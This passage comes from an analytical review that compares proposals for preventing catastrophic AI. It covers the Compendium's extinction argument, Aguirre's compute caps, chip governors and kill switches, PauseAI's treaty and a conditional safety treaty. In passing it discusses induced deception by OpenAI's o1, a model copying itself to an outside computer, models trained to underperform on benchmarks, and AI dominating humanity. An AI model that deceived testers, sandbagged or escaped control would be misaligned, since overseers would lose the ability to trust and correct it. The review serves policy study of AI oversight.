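6. People could not control such a system. It would reshape the world without caring what happened to them, much as humans have driven other species to extinction without meaning them any harm.

The claim about brute force is hard to reconcile with the claim about rapid growth, because if progress depends on chips and electricity, a million artificial researchers would still have to wait for more data centres. Leahy thinks present methods are extremely wasteful. He told the Future of Life Institute that undiscovered algorithms could be ten to a million times more efficient than deep learning, the technique behind today's models. With the right program, he thought, a modern laptop might be enough for human-level intelligence. If so, an artificial researcher could get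 past the shortage of chips by finding a better algorithm.

That would reconcile the two claims, but Leahy's main evidence is that he knows of no law ruling it out. If the lack of a theory of intelligence counts against people who expect progress to stall, it counts equally against his confidence that progress will speed up.

A reader also found an error in the Compendium's figures on resources, which compared the electricity use of the largest data centres to that of 1,000 average American households. The reader pointed out that xAI's cluster in Memphis, with 100,000 H100 chips, draws about 150 megawatts. An average household draws 1.23 kilowatts, so the cluster uses as much as 121,000 households. The authors had probably confused the power a site draws with the energy needed to train one model, and they promised to check. The corrected figure helps their case, because it makes electricity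 a more plausible limit on growth.

### What would it take to live with superintelligence?

The Compendium calls for Nobel-level breakthroughs and "billions or trillions of dollars" because it defines the problem broadly. Making a model obey one user would solve only part of it. Somebody would also have to reconcile the incompatible goals of countries and religions. And people would need better science in every technical field to foresee the consequences of what they asked for.

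Leahy adds the political problem of building institutions that reliably bring about what citizens want. He would be happy for three generations of mathematicians to work on the deepest of these questions, but in November 2024 he thought the deadline was only a couple of years away.

One reader thought this asked for too much. The reader argued that people wouldn't have to agree on values beforehand if developers aligned an AI to a constitution with procedures for settling conflicts and amending itself. This is a good answer to the problem of disagreement, since countries already live with their divisions this way. But nobody knows how to make a superintelligence follow a constitution.

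The price range, "billions or trillions", is too wide to guide a budget. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* puts the cost of the Apollo programme at roughly $200 billion in today's money and describes such a sum as entirely affordable if it bought safe superintelligence. The range could mean a small fraction of Apollo's cost or many times more. The Compendium presents time as a greater concern than money.

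### Why they distrust current safety work

Leahy and colleagues think technical safety research is failing and sometimes makes things worse. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, can also help companies build better ones. They dismiss scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check, as training away one visible fault after another, which may hide problems instead of solving them. If AI did the alignment research, people would still have to check the results, and that checking would become the slowest part.

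A reader who accepted the last point objected to the other two, saying that the Compendium did not explain how interpretability speeds up the race and that scalable oversight includes too many different methods to dismiss together. The reader is right. It is reasonable to say that these methods are insufficient, but the Compendium gave little evidence that they do harm.

Like Miotti and Wasil, the Compendium objects that responsible scaling policies are reactive and don't make companies prove safety first. The same reader replied that the policies define dangerous levels of ability before any model reaches them. That is true, but someone still has to admit that a model has reached the level. The Compendium predicts that people will dispute every warning sign when it comes.

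The Compendium's own example shows how easily this happens. It cited reports that OpenAI's o1 model had behaved deceptively, and criticized people for explaining the reports away. A reader replied that the testers had induced the deception to measure what the model could do, so the results were weak evidence of what o1 would do unprompted. The Compendium's writers said they would reread the evidence and probably change the wording.

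The Compendium treated Anthropic less fairly. It quoted Anthropic's statement that the company generally didn't publish work that might speed up AI progress, then accused the company of breaking its word by releasing Claude. A reader supplied the rest of the passage, in which Anthropic explained that it had held Claude back in 2022 and released it once the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. Anthropic evidently used "publish" to mean publishing its methods.

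### Who keeps the race going?

Leahy told the Future of Life Institute that money alone does not explain the race. He divides the people in it into five overlapping groups:

- utopists, who want to build AGI first because they trust themselves to use it well (he puts Anthropic here)
- big technology companies, which want power and now supply most of the resources
- accelerationists, who think all new technology is good
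- zealots, a small group who would welcome AI replacing humanity
- opportunists, who would leave for the next profitable technology

He compares the companies' lobbying to that of the tobacco industry, which called for more studies to delay regulation. His example is a Senate hearing where, he says, Sam Altman let a senator interpret Altman's 2015 warning about humanity's survival as a warning about jobs. Altman did answer by talking about jobs, but he also told the hearing that the technology could go badly wrong, so the comparison fits some lobbying better than it fits his testimony.

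Leahy does not think most of these people are evil. He says anyone who refuses to race leaves the field to people who worry less. He therefore argues that a laboratory chief who fears extinction should go to the president, the United Nations and the newspapers to ask for help in stopping everyone at once.

### Public knowledge as the bottleneck

The Compendium gives ordinary readers much more modest advice, which is to talk to friends and family, post about the danger on social media and write to their politicians. Leahy and colleagues group such actions under civics, communication and coordination. Their aim is global governance mature enough to develop technology "conscientiously and justly". This is the closest they come to an exit condition, but they propose no test for when governance is mature enough. Leahy thinks humanity should decide democratically whether to build AGI at all.

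The Compendium leaves out a planned section on how these small actions would add up to preventing extinction, because it was not ready in time. Scammell sketched an answer in a comment under the launch post. He wrote that A Narrow Path starts from what it would take to stop superintelligence and works backwards. In his view, a plan needs replacing if it would fail even if governments carried out every part of it, and he objects to responsible scaling policies for this reason. Once a company detects a dangerous ability, he argued, it would still need measures as drastic as those in A Narrow Path, which the policies don't provide.

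The Compendium starts from what people can do today. Scammell conceded that talking and organising fall short of the measures in A Narrow Path, but he called both bottlenecks, meaning that every good plan needs them. He saw no way to win unless the danger became common knowledge around the world and far more people acted on it.

Leahy told the Future of Life Institute that politicians lose their jobs if they keep raising a strange subject, but can safely discuss one that voters keep writing about. This helps explain why common knowledge matters. Persuading officials in private is not enough, because they also have to know that other people take the danger seriously.

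### Are the actions too small?

One reader, Akash, liked the practical advice but thought posting on Twitter was too modest a recommendation for the most important issue in the world. Akash doubted that someone would leave a senior job in AI safety to do that, wanted more ambitious examples, and asked whether people should join government bodies such as the AI safety institutes.

Scammell accepted much of this. He said the authors had written mainly for newcomers and that a second version should suggest bigger projects. Speaking only for himself, he called government work good and necessary, but warned that officials tend to adopt the companies' reactive approach. He wanted people to make the necessary rules politically acceptable rather than weaken them. He also advised them to explain technical issues patiently to officials before assuming hostility.

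Leahy defended small actions more firmly, arguing that people who make extinction their whole identity tend to burn out and that most government work is boring anyway. He knows a man who emails his local legislators a weekly summary of AI news and has got three meetings that way. Leahy would like two people in every American state to do the same.

This is a sensible way to recruit volunteers, since a weekly email takes almost no effort. But much more has to happen between three meetings and a treaty, and the Compendium doesn't say what. A campaign needs to know roughly which officials have to act, and in what order. ControlAI later supplied much of this information.

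### Does the argument prove extinction?

Several readers thought the Compendium reached its conclusion about extinction too quickly. One said that it contained no detailed argument for extinction beyond the comparison with other species, and asked that it say so openly. Another used the same comparison to argue that a superintelligence might protect humans, since people have created nature reserves and even begun trying to bring back the mammoth as they have grown more knowledgeable.

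The authors replied that they had heard this criticism from several people, mostly technical readers, and were working on the arguments. They were less willing to change their tone. When a reader suggested admitting early on how crazy the claim sounds to most people, one author answered that hedging like this would make them seem defensive and more uncertain than they were.

The gap partly reflects the intended audience. In a comment that appears in *A path to human autonomy*, alignment researcher John Wentworth described the document as meant to be a relatively complete introduction for nontechnical people. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, review a fuller argument that advanced AI would seek power, could obtain it, and might cause a catastrophe as a result. They stress that the argument depends on certain assumptions, which a newcomer deserves to know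 and can't learn from a comparison with extinct animals.

The Compendium could have defended a weaker conclusion, that humans will permanently lose control of the world. That would be reason enough for most of the restrictions it proposes. One critic expected AI systems to gain most of the world's wealth and power lawfully, without a coup, and thought people might keep a place through legal tradition and trade, or by enhancing their own minds. Another reader doubted that trade would protect people once their labour was worth less than the trouble of employing them. Both expected humans to lose control, but they disagreed about how it would happen and how badly people would fare.

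Leahy and Alfour moved some way towards this position in a March 2025 podcast interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Compendium* (2025). They spoke of "intelligence domination", in which an advanced AI subordinates humanity as humans dominate less intelligent species. They also distinguished alignment from two other kinds of safety, corrigibility (people can correct or stop the system) and boundedness (the system stays within known limits). The distinction helps because a government could demand limits on a system before anyone settles what its values should be.

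The Compendium is presented as a living document and has been corrected several times. The patches announced under the launch post fixed typos, a mistaken claim about which company built the first 100,000-chip cluster, and a comparison of training costs that mixed up two sizes of GPT-2. None of these corrections changed the argument.

### Is there enough political support?

The harshest reader thought the project was politically hopeless. The reader wrote that fewer than a dozen people attended PauseAI's protests, and that an uncharitable person could mistake the governance chapter for a manifesto for world domination. The reader also thought a better-written document would change nothing, because most people had heard about alignment and found it unconvincing.

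Leahy, by contrast, told the Future of Life Institute that many of the powerful people he met, including billionaires, had never heard the arguments. Later events support him. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, published a resignation post that spread widely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the panic that followed as millions of people learned, evidently for the first time, that leading researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, or higher.

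Even so, people can understand the danger and still choose not to stop. The same harsh reader cited Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* as proof that writing on these themes can find a large audience. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also took superintelligence and its dangers seriously, but concluded that the United States had to build it before China did. Governments that learn how powerful AI may become could easily reach his conclusion instead of Leahy's.

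## What do Aguirre, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory propose instead?

Leahy and colleagues want people to understand the danger but mostly leave the rules to others. Aguirre, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory each propose rules. Aguirre would cap computation and hold companies legally liable for the riskiest systems. PauseAI wants a treaty that stops the training of the most powerful general models. The Existential Risk Observatory would let training continue under supervision until official testers found the risk unacceptable.

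### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre takes the letters of AGI to stand for three separate properties. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or take complex actions in the world without much human oversight. It has strong generality if it can do many things nobody trained it for and learn new ones. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

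By these definitions, a self-driving car is strong only in autonomy, GPT-4 only in generality and AlphaFold only in intelligence. Only people now combine all three at a high level, so Aguirre thinks a machine that did so could replace them outright. A system that lacks one of the three is easier to manage, because a narrow system does a predictable kind of work, a passive one waits for a person to act, and a weak one cannot outperform the experts who check it. He expects AGI to be dangerous even if it obeys its owners, because it would concentrate power in their hands and could provoke a war.

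His rules become stricter as these properties accumulate.

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirements | No requirements |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirements | Depends on the risk and the use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing that the risk stays within set limits, and a kill switch nobody can remove |
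| 4 | Above either computing cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

AGI is in tier 3, so the table does not ban it. As under Miotti and Wasil's plan, a strict regulator would have to refuse every application, but a lenient one might accept a company's test results, which would make AGI legal. Only the tier 4 ban, which Aguirre aims at superintelligence, doesn't depend on a regulator's judgement.

A Narrow Path calls for outright bans instead. Aguirre endorses that plan too, but he notes in *How to not build AGI*, the enforcement chapter of Keep the Future Human, that it would take even more political will and coordination than his own.

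### The two caps

The first cap limits the computation behind anything an AI produces to 10²⁷ FLOP. No one had used that much to train a model by March 2025, so no company would have had to withdraw a product. The cap is about 50 times the estimated training computation for GPT-4 and 1,000 times MIRI's limit. But a cap this high does little about dangers that begin below it. Aguirre concedes that a cap is unlikely to prevent an AGI capable of disrupting society unless it is quite low, and he relies on liability and licensing for that.

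The second cap is 10²⁰ FLOP/s for running a model. Keep the Future Human equates this to about 100,000 H100 chips working as one system. The original GPT-4 needed only about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to produce text as fast as a person thinks, but newer models that reason before answering need far more. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each puzzle in a test called ARC-AGI, and that a competent person solves one in 10 to 100 seconds. Matching that speed would have taken o3 about 10²⁰ FLOP/s, so the cap would have let the best reasoning system of early 2025 solve these puzzles about as fast as a person. More efficient models could go faster under the same cap.

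Limiting the running of models fills a gap in MIRI's agreement, which caps only training.

Developers often train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Aguirre would count the larger model's computation toward the small model's total, so that a company could not hide a big training run by releasing only the small model. He counts operations at 16-bit precision and would convert other formats, whereas Miotti's 2023 treaty counted only 32-bit operations. If staff train several models and discard the failures, his rules don't count the discarded runs, even though the company may have learned a great deal from them.

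### Controls built into the chips

Aguirre wants the chips themselves to enforce the caps. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key for signing messages and would accept instructions from a "governor", by default the company that sold the chip. The governor could license a small amount of computation at a time and shut a model down by withholding the next licence. It could also limit the size of a cluster by restricting which chips can connect to each other.

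The governor would locate a chip by timing its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a millisecond can be at most 150 kilometres away. Several governors could share control, and a licence would be valid only if enough of them signed it.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre says that the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version of these controls, which he compares to the way Apple locks stolen phones. *International Agreements on AI Safety* is more cautious, calling for more research on whether such controls are feasible and warning that countries might have to retrofit or retire chips already in use. The comparison with phones is somewhat optimistic, because a government could devote money and laboratories that a phone thief lacks to breaking the lock on chips in its own data centres.

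Aguirre admits that, within a country, the scheme looks a lot like nationalising computation. He still prefers it to a merger between governments and the leading AI companies.

### Liability first, regulation later

The European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. Aguirre fears that AI will advance too quickly for governments to wait that long, so he wants legislators to start by clarifying who pays for harm.

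Anyone who built or ran a system strong in all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for the damage even if nobody proved negligence. Strict liability already applies to explosives and wild animals. Liability would also be joint and several, so all the companies responsible would have to answer for the harm and settle among themselves how to split the payment. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

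A developer could escape strict liability, and face ordinary fault-based rules instead, by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Aguirre would also exempt small systems, with a threshold no higher than a tenth of the caps. At the highest threshold he allows, a model with all three properties would be exempt if its training took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, several times the estimate for GPT-4. That exemption seems too broad for a law about AGI.

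Damages also cannot deter a disaster that leaves nobody alive to sue, and a company that believes its system is safe will not expect to pay them. Aguirre accepts that liability is ultimately the wrong tool for large-scale risks. The provision that lets a judge halt dangerous training before any harm occurs is probably more useful.

### From an American pause to an international agency

Aguirre gives an example of how governments could introduce the caps in four steps:

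1. The US executive branch asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. The request covers companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use American-made chips. American diplomats urge other countries to do the same.
2. Within about a year, the United States requires companies to register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Chips in any fast cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s must regularly get permission from a remote governor to continue.
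3. The United States, China and any other country that can make advanced chips negotiate an agreement and create an agency modelled on the IAEA. Members restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that stay out.
4. Chips report their use directly to the agency. The agency and its members agree on the limits, which become law in each member country.

The first step would require little of companies, since none had yet reached the cap, but it is only a request. Aguirre would also tell other countries that the United States may lift its pause if they do not comply. This is an odd threat for someone who thinks a superintelligence would absorb the power of whichever country built it. It might work on a government that only fears losing to the United States. A government that shared Aguirre's view would expect the United States to suffer as well, and might doubt that the United States would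 carry out the threat.

The same agency could lower the caps as algorithms improved, or raise them if that seemed safe. Aguirre suggests provable safety guarantees as the standard for raising them, which is the closest he comes to saying when the restrictions could end. In Keep the Future Human, he leaves open whether humanity should later build a controllable AGI, or even let machines run the world. He asks only that people decide after a global discussion and with a deep scientific understanding of AI.

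### What Tool AI is meant to supply

Aguirre's alternative to AGI is Tool AI, meaning systems that extend what people can do and stay under their control. He thinks it could provide almost everything people want from AGI. For example, human physicists could do better nuclear physics with better tools, so people don't need an artificial physicist. The same goes for biologists and chemists working on new medicines.

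In *Engineering the future*, from *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes combining general models of roughly human ability with narrow AI and ordinary software. No single part would be close to AGI, and people could follow how the parts worked together. The developer of any system that acted on its own would have to state the probability of a failure and justify the figure. Like Miotti, Aguirre would prefer a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always switch the system off.

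Aguirre wants the American government to run an Apollo programme for trustworthy AI instead of a Manhattan Project for AGI. The programme would fund secure chips and scientific research, and use AI to rewrite existing software so that people could verify its security. He also wants AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests first. Other tools could trace where a claim came from or mediate disputes.

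Tool AI would still bring fraud, manipulation and large job losses. Aguirre asks whether people could manage it and answers "a clear…maybe". He would restrict the release of powerful models that anyone can modify, and would probably introduce some form of universal basic income.

He also concedes that cures for diseases would take longer without AGI, but he replies that humanity can wait until AGI is safe and almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits. That is true of a short wait, but if the wait lasted several decades, many of the people now alive would die before they could benefit.

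The boundary between a tool and an agent may be harder to maintain. Aguirre writes that developers can turn a language model into an agent by adding a software wrapper. A very capable, general model that only answers questions already has two of the three properties, and a customer might easily add the third. His liability rules address this by treating a system as passive only if it would stay passive after modest modification. Read strictly, that test would exclude many of the "oracles" he wants to allow.

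### PauseAI's proposal and its revisions

PauseAI's proposal of October 2024 would pause the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. It covers any general model that has more than 10¹² parameters (weights), takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or seems likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. Narrow systems such as cancer detectors are exempt. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the estimate given earlier, so the compute limit is slightly stricter than a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4.

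An international agency modelled on the IAEA would have to approve the release of models and any new training run above a certain size. PauseAI gives a billion parameters as an example of this threshold, a thousandth of the upper limit. Models that small can run on a laptop, so the agency would have to review many applications.

In February 2025, PauseAI changed the headline to a "temporary pause" on "the most powerful general AI systems". It kept the numerical limits but replaced the third condition, a comparison with GPT-4, with a score of 86 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 academic subjects. GPT-4 had scored about that, so the revision changed how PauseAI described the pause more than whom it would affect. The new condition is easier to measure, but developers would have to predict the score before training, and a company could train its model to answer some questions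 wrongly. Cheaper models will also reach 86 percent as methods improve, so the condition would gradually apply to smaller developers even if nobody amended it.

The October version called for a treaty signed by every UN member state. By February, PauseAI had concluded that the AI summits were producing nothing binding, and it asked for a faster process that no single country could veto. But it considers the United States and China crucial, so either could still wreck the treaty by staying out, even without a formal veto.

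In the April 2026 version, PauseAI names the body the International AI Safety Agency and adds a safeguard. It says a large enough coalition of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman AI even if it was safe, and could object to the instructions or values its makers gave it. This makes the phrase "democratic control", which has been in the proposal since 2024, somewhat more concrete. But it would also make the pause harder to end, because solving alignment would no longer be enough.

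PauseAI has given different conditions for ending the pause. In both earlier versions, training may resume once people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. If alignment is impossible, it may never resume. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* asks for a global halt on the same terms. In the charter it adopted in March, PauseAI Global (2026) asks for a pause until binding international safety standards are in place, and denies wanting a permanent stop. Governments could meet the charter's condition by passing laws, even if researchers still had no idea how to control a superintelligence. The earlier, stricter condition fits the movement's purpose better. In a 2026 appeal for funds, PauseAI calls the pause a way to prevent catastrophe and says nobody should build superintelligence until or unless people can keep it under control.

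Critics of pausing worry that chips will keep improving during a pause, so that AI leaps ahead as soon as the pause ends. PauseAI's *mitigating pause failures* proposes pausing the relevant improvements in computing as well. Critics also say that researchers need to build new models to learn how to make them safe. In response, PauseAI would let the authorities approve certain training runs. The authorities would then need a way to tell, before training, which runs are safe enough to approve, a problem that also troubled MAGIC's designers.

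### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

In the Existential Risk Observatory's paper, Scholefield, Martin and Otto Barten propose that governments agree on how to supervise advanced AI and on who can order a halt. Governments would not have to stop anything on the day they sign.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a treaty that would place every model above a compute threshold under supervision. AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold. Earlier proposals reviewed in the paper would start regulating at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The treaty would cover both civilian and military projects, with no laboratory exempt, and would need both the United States and China to take part.

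The institutes would test a model several times during its development, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private auditors would check the company's security and its attitude to risk, as inspectors do at nuclear plants. If an institute found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to make sure its development paused. An international body might carry out inspections, but each state would enforce the rules at home.

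Scholefield and her co-authors do not define "unacceptable". They suggest that institutes could ask for proof that a risk stays below a stated level. They cite the American nuclear regulator's goal of keeping the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per year, but nobody can yet calculate such a figure for an AI system.

The institutes are also national bodies. Some of the most sensitive tests may be possible only in the developer's home country, so other members would have to trust the results. In early 2025 China had no official institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

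The paper sets no condition for ending a pause, which would presumably end when the institutes were satisfied with the model. Barten thinks effective regulation could make alignment unnecessary for survival. In a discussion below the Existential Risk Observatory's announcement, he argued that in a world with many AGIs, somebody would eventually fail to align one, and the aligned systems might not be able to stop it. If a treaty prevented all unsafe projects, aligned systems wouldn't need to stop an unaligned one. But the treaty would have to work for as long as anyone could build one.

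### Should a pause wait for evidence of danger?

Governments would find a conditional treaty easier to sign. A government that doubts the danger gives up little at first, since its companies can keep training and it doesn't expect the pause to come. If it fears the danger, it gets inspectors, chip records and experienced testers in place before it needs them. British and American institutes had already begun some of this work by jointly testing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Scholefield and her co-authors also suspect that people may react only to concrete harm, so they want companies to report incidents that could build support for stricter measures.

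Testers may recognise the danger too late, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* provides much of the evidence for this. Rewording a test question can significantly change a model's performance. The British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

Even a clear test result may not settle whether a model is dangerous. The paper cites the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model can pass a test of biology knowledge without being able to help a beginner make a weapon. He proposes tests that would convince almost anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether AI enables non-experts to make one. It is hard to imagine an equally convincing test for loss of control that would be safe to run.

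On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, MIRI's drafters give the same reason for not waiting. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre adds the practical objection that once a company has spent heavily on a system, it will be under enormous pressure to use it, and the system could be stolen. He therefore thinks it dangerous to build systems first and decide afterwards whether they are safe.

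Testing during development reduces this problem but does not remove it. The treaty is ambiguous about what happens when the testers are unsure. One sentence requires the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, and the next requires a pause if they determine that it does. With present methods, an institute will often be unable to establish either. Development would then have to stop under the first sentence but could continue under the second.

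If uncertainty is enough to stop a model, the treaty works much like ControlAI's licences and could halt most advanced training immediately, but it would no longer appeal to governments that doubt the danger. If the institutes have to prove the danger, those governments may well sign, but the treaty protects people only from risks that someone can demonstrate in time.

Governments could reduce the ambiguity by agreeing beforehand on specific test results that would trigger a pause, such as a model copying itself to an outside computer without permission. They would be debating what justifies a pause before a company had billions of dollars at stake. This would still miss dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

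## Which plans demand more than MIRI's, and which demand less?

None of the other plans is stricter than MIRI's on every point. ControlAI would forbid some AI systems that MIRI would allow, and would license some training runs that MIRI would ban. Aguirre and the Existential Risk Observatory ask for less on most points. But Aguirre would also cap the computing power anyone may use to run a model, whereas MIRI's agreement limits chip speed only where this helps inspectors tell training from ordinary use.

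### Seven points of comparison

The ControlAI column below combines A Narrow Path with the 2025 brief for lawmakers. The Compendium is left out because it contains no rules of its own.

| | MIRI | ControlAI | Aguirre | PauseAI | Existential Risk Observatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is banned | Training above the limit; ASI by any means | Superintelligence, breakout, unbounded AIs and AIs improving AIs, at any scale | Any AI above either cap | Training the most powerful general models | Nothing at first; later, models that testers find too risky |
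| Compute threshold | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitoring above 10²² | Licences above 10²⁵ FLOP and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Caps of 10²⁷ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Pause above 10²⁵ FLOP | Safety institutes decide |
| Limits on research | New training methods, better AI chips, scattered training | No major role for AI in AI research | None specified | Relevant improvements in computing | None specified |
| Who enforces | Member states and inspectors; the US and China hold vetoes | National regulators, then an international commission | Controls in chips, courts, later an international agency | An international agency | National institutes and governments |
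| Non-members | No AI chips; sanctions; force as a last resort | Sanctions, in general terms | No advanced chips | Needs the US and China to join | Needs the US and China to join |
| Exempt laboratory | None, but exemptions for specific activities | GUARD | None | None, but some runs may win approval | None |
| Exit condition | Years of success in alignment, among other conditions | At least 20 years, and a science of intelligence | Provable safety, to raise the caps | Known safe methods and democratic control | Institutes satisfied with the model |

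The bans on training start anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Governments have used thresholds in the same range for much milder rules. As *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes, the European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a vetoed California bill would have used the same threshold. MIRI would prohibit some models that are too small for the EU's systemic-risk category.

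Crossing MIRI's threshold makes a training run illegal, while crossing ControlAI's means that the developer has to apply for a licence.

### Two training runs

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4. It estimates that xAI used 25 times as much, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. Suppose a company wanted to start a general-purpose training run of each size while the plans were in force.

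Both runs would be illegal under MIRI's plan, because the smaller is 20 times the ban threshold and the larger is 500 times. The Technical Body could exempt a run of either size for something like medical technology, but it is unlikely to do so for a general chatbot.

Under ControlAI's plan, both runs need a training licence because they exceed the threshold by factors of 2 and 50. Approval then depends on whether the company can present a safety case and keep within the four bans, not on the size of the run. A lenient regulator could approve the larger run, at 500 times MIRI's limit, while a strict one would refuse both.

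Aguirre's training cap would allow both runs, because the smaller uses 2 percent of it and the larger uses half. In the United States, the company would have to register both, because they exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. His liability rules might treat them differently, because the exemption for small systems could reach 10²⁶ FLOP and so cover only the smaller model.

**PauseAI.** Both runs exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and would have to wait, unless the agency approved them as safe.

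**The Existential Risk Observatory.** The treaty sets no compute threshold, but among the proposals Scholefield and her co-authors review, those that set one for regulation put it at 10²⁵ FLOP or lower. A threshold in that range would bring both runs under supervision. The company could go ahead until an institute objected.

Miotti and Wasil's 2023 plan would have reserved both runs for MAGIC. Tolga Bilge, who later co-wrote A Narrow Path, drafted a Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation that proposed a laboratory like MAGIC. As *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports, his laboratory would handle everything above 10²³ FLOP, but nobody, including the laboratory, could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 would have come in just under that limit, while Grok 4 would have used 20 times the limit. ControlAI's brief has no such limit.

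If both models already existed when the rules took effect, MIRI would let people keep using them. Their owners could train them further with up to 10²³ FLOP, a two-hundredth of the computation used for GPT-4 and a five-thousandth of that used for Grok 4. ControlAI would require a safety case before anyone deployed either model, so a strict regulator could take both off the market. ControlAI would judge later modifications by whether they made the model significantly more capable, without setting a FLOP limit. MIRI's shutdown could therefore be less disruptive than ControlAI's licensing system for someone who already depends on a chatbot.

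### The same comparison in chips

MIRI's limit is 16 chips. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so ControlAI's licensing threshold of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s corresponds to about 100 chips, and Aguirre's cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s to about 100,000.

If the chips worked at full speed without interruption, which they never do in practice, the two training runs would take this long:

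- On MIRI's 16 chips, the GPT-4 run would take about 40 years and the Grok 4 run almost a thousand.
- On ControlAI's 100 chips, they would take about 6.3 years and 158 years. Reaching the licensing threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 3.2 years.
- On Aguirre's 100,000 chips, they would take a little over two days and 58 days. Reaching his training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 116 days.

These limits have different purposes. MIRI and ControlAI want to make large training runs impractically slow on unmonitored hardware. Aguirre's limit of 100,000 chips caps how many anyone may use to run a model and isn't meant to slow training. To restrict training, he relies on registration and on remote permission for any fast cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 1,000 chips. A cluster just below that size would need about eight months for the GPT-4 run. A company that didn't register the run would be breaking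 the law, but the chips would not block it.

MIRI's agreement would demand more than ControlAI's brief from the owner of 50 H100s. By MIRI's figures, such a cluster cost around $1.5 million in 2025, which a large university could afford. Under MIRI's agreement, the university would have to declare the cluster, put it in a monitored facility and accept continuous verification. It would not need a compute licence under ControlAI's brief. A cloud company with 200 chips would need that licence, but its main duties would be to track the hardware and check who its customers were.

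ControlAI's threshold is also ambiguous, because the brief doesn't say at what precision to count operations. An H100 is about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, so counting at 8-bit would cut the threshold from 100 chips to the 50 calculated earlier. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting operations both as 16-bit equivalents and in the format actually used, then taking the higher total, so a developer gains nothing by changing formats.

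MIRI's plan also treats chips as a single cluster if they are in the same place, are linked by fast connections, or share a workload. Three servers with eight H100s each would exceed the limit if they were in the same building. ControlAI's brief applies to data centres and cloud providers and leaves such questions to the regulator. That is normal for a document meant to persuade lawmakers, but a company with chips in several buildings would want to know whether they count as one cluster.

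### Is ControlAI's plan stricter than MIRI's?

ControlAI's plan clearly allows larger training runs than MIRI's. It may make up for this by banning dangerous capabilities at any scale and by requiring more domestic regulation, but that is less clear. The texts of the two plans support the claim about capabilities better than the claim about regulation.

ControlAI's four bans apply at any scale. Scher and colleagues also forbid superintelligence "by any means", but they count an AI as superintelligent only if it could destroy humanity. ControlAI sets a much lower threshold, forbidding any AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks.

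ControlAI would ban a program that does most office work better than people do, even if it took only 10²¹ FLOP to train. Under MIRI's agreement, the developer would not have had to report the training run, and the program would not count as superintelligence if it was unable to destroy humanity. The coalition could still respond by lowering the agreement's thresholds, though this would affect future programs more than the existing one. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the Technical Body could lower the thresholds immediately for thirty days, and the Executive Council could then keep them lower after that.

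MIRI's agreement and ControlAI's brief differ most clearly in how they treat research. If a few mathematicians, working on paper, found a way to train general models with a tenth of the computation, MIRI's agreement would restrict this work and could forbid them to publish it. Nothing in ControlAI's brief would stop them, because they made the discovery without AI.

Now suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to redesign and retrain a small network that looks for tumours. Scher and colleagues encourage research on medical applications and would allow this, provided the agent used no restricted methods. ControlAI's brief says that AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems, which would rule this out because the tumour detector is an AI system. A sensible regulator would probably find a way to permit it, but taken literally, each plan forbids something apparently harmless that the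 other allows.

MIRI's approach is better suited to stopping algorithmic progress, because it also applies to human researchers. ControlAI's would be more useful against a company that handed its research over to its models. MIRI's plan would restrict much of that company's research too, but inspectors under the plan are not supposed to monitor what people ask existing models to do. Scher acknowledged in his August 2025 talk that it is hard to verify compliance, particularly to tell benign AI from dangerous AI. That difficulty affects ControlAI's bans more, because they depend on what a system can do, while most of MIRI's depend on things inspectors can count.

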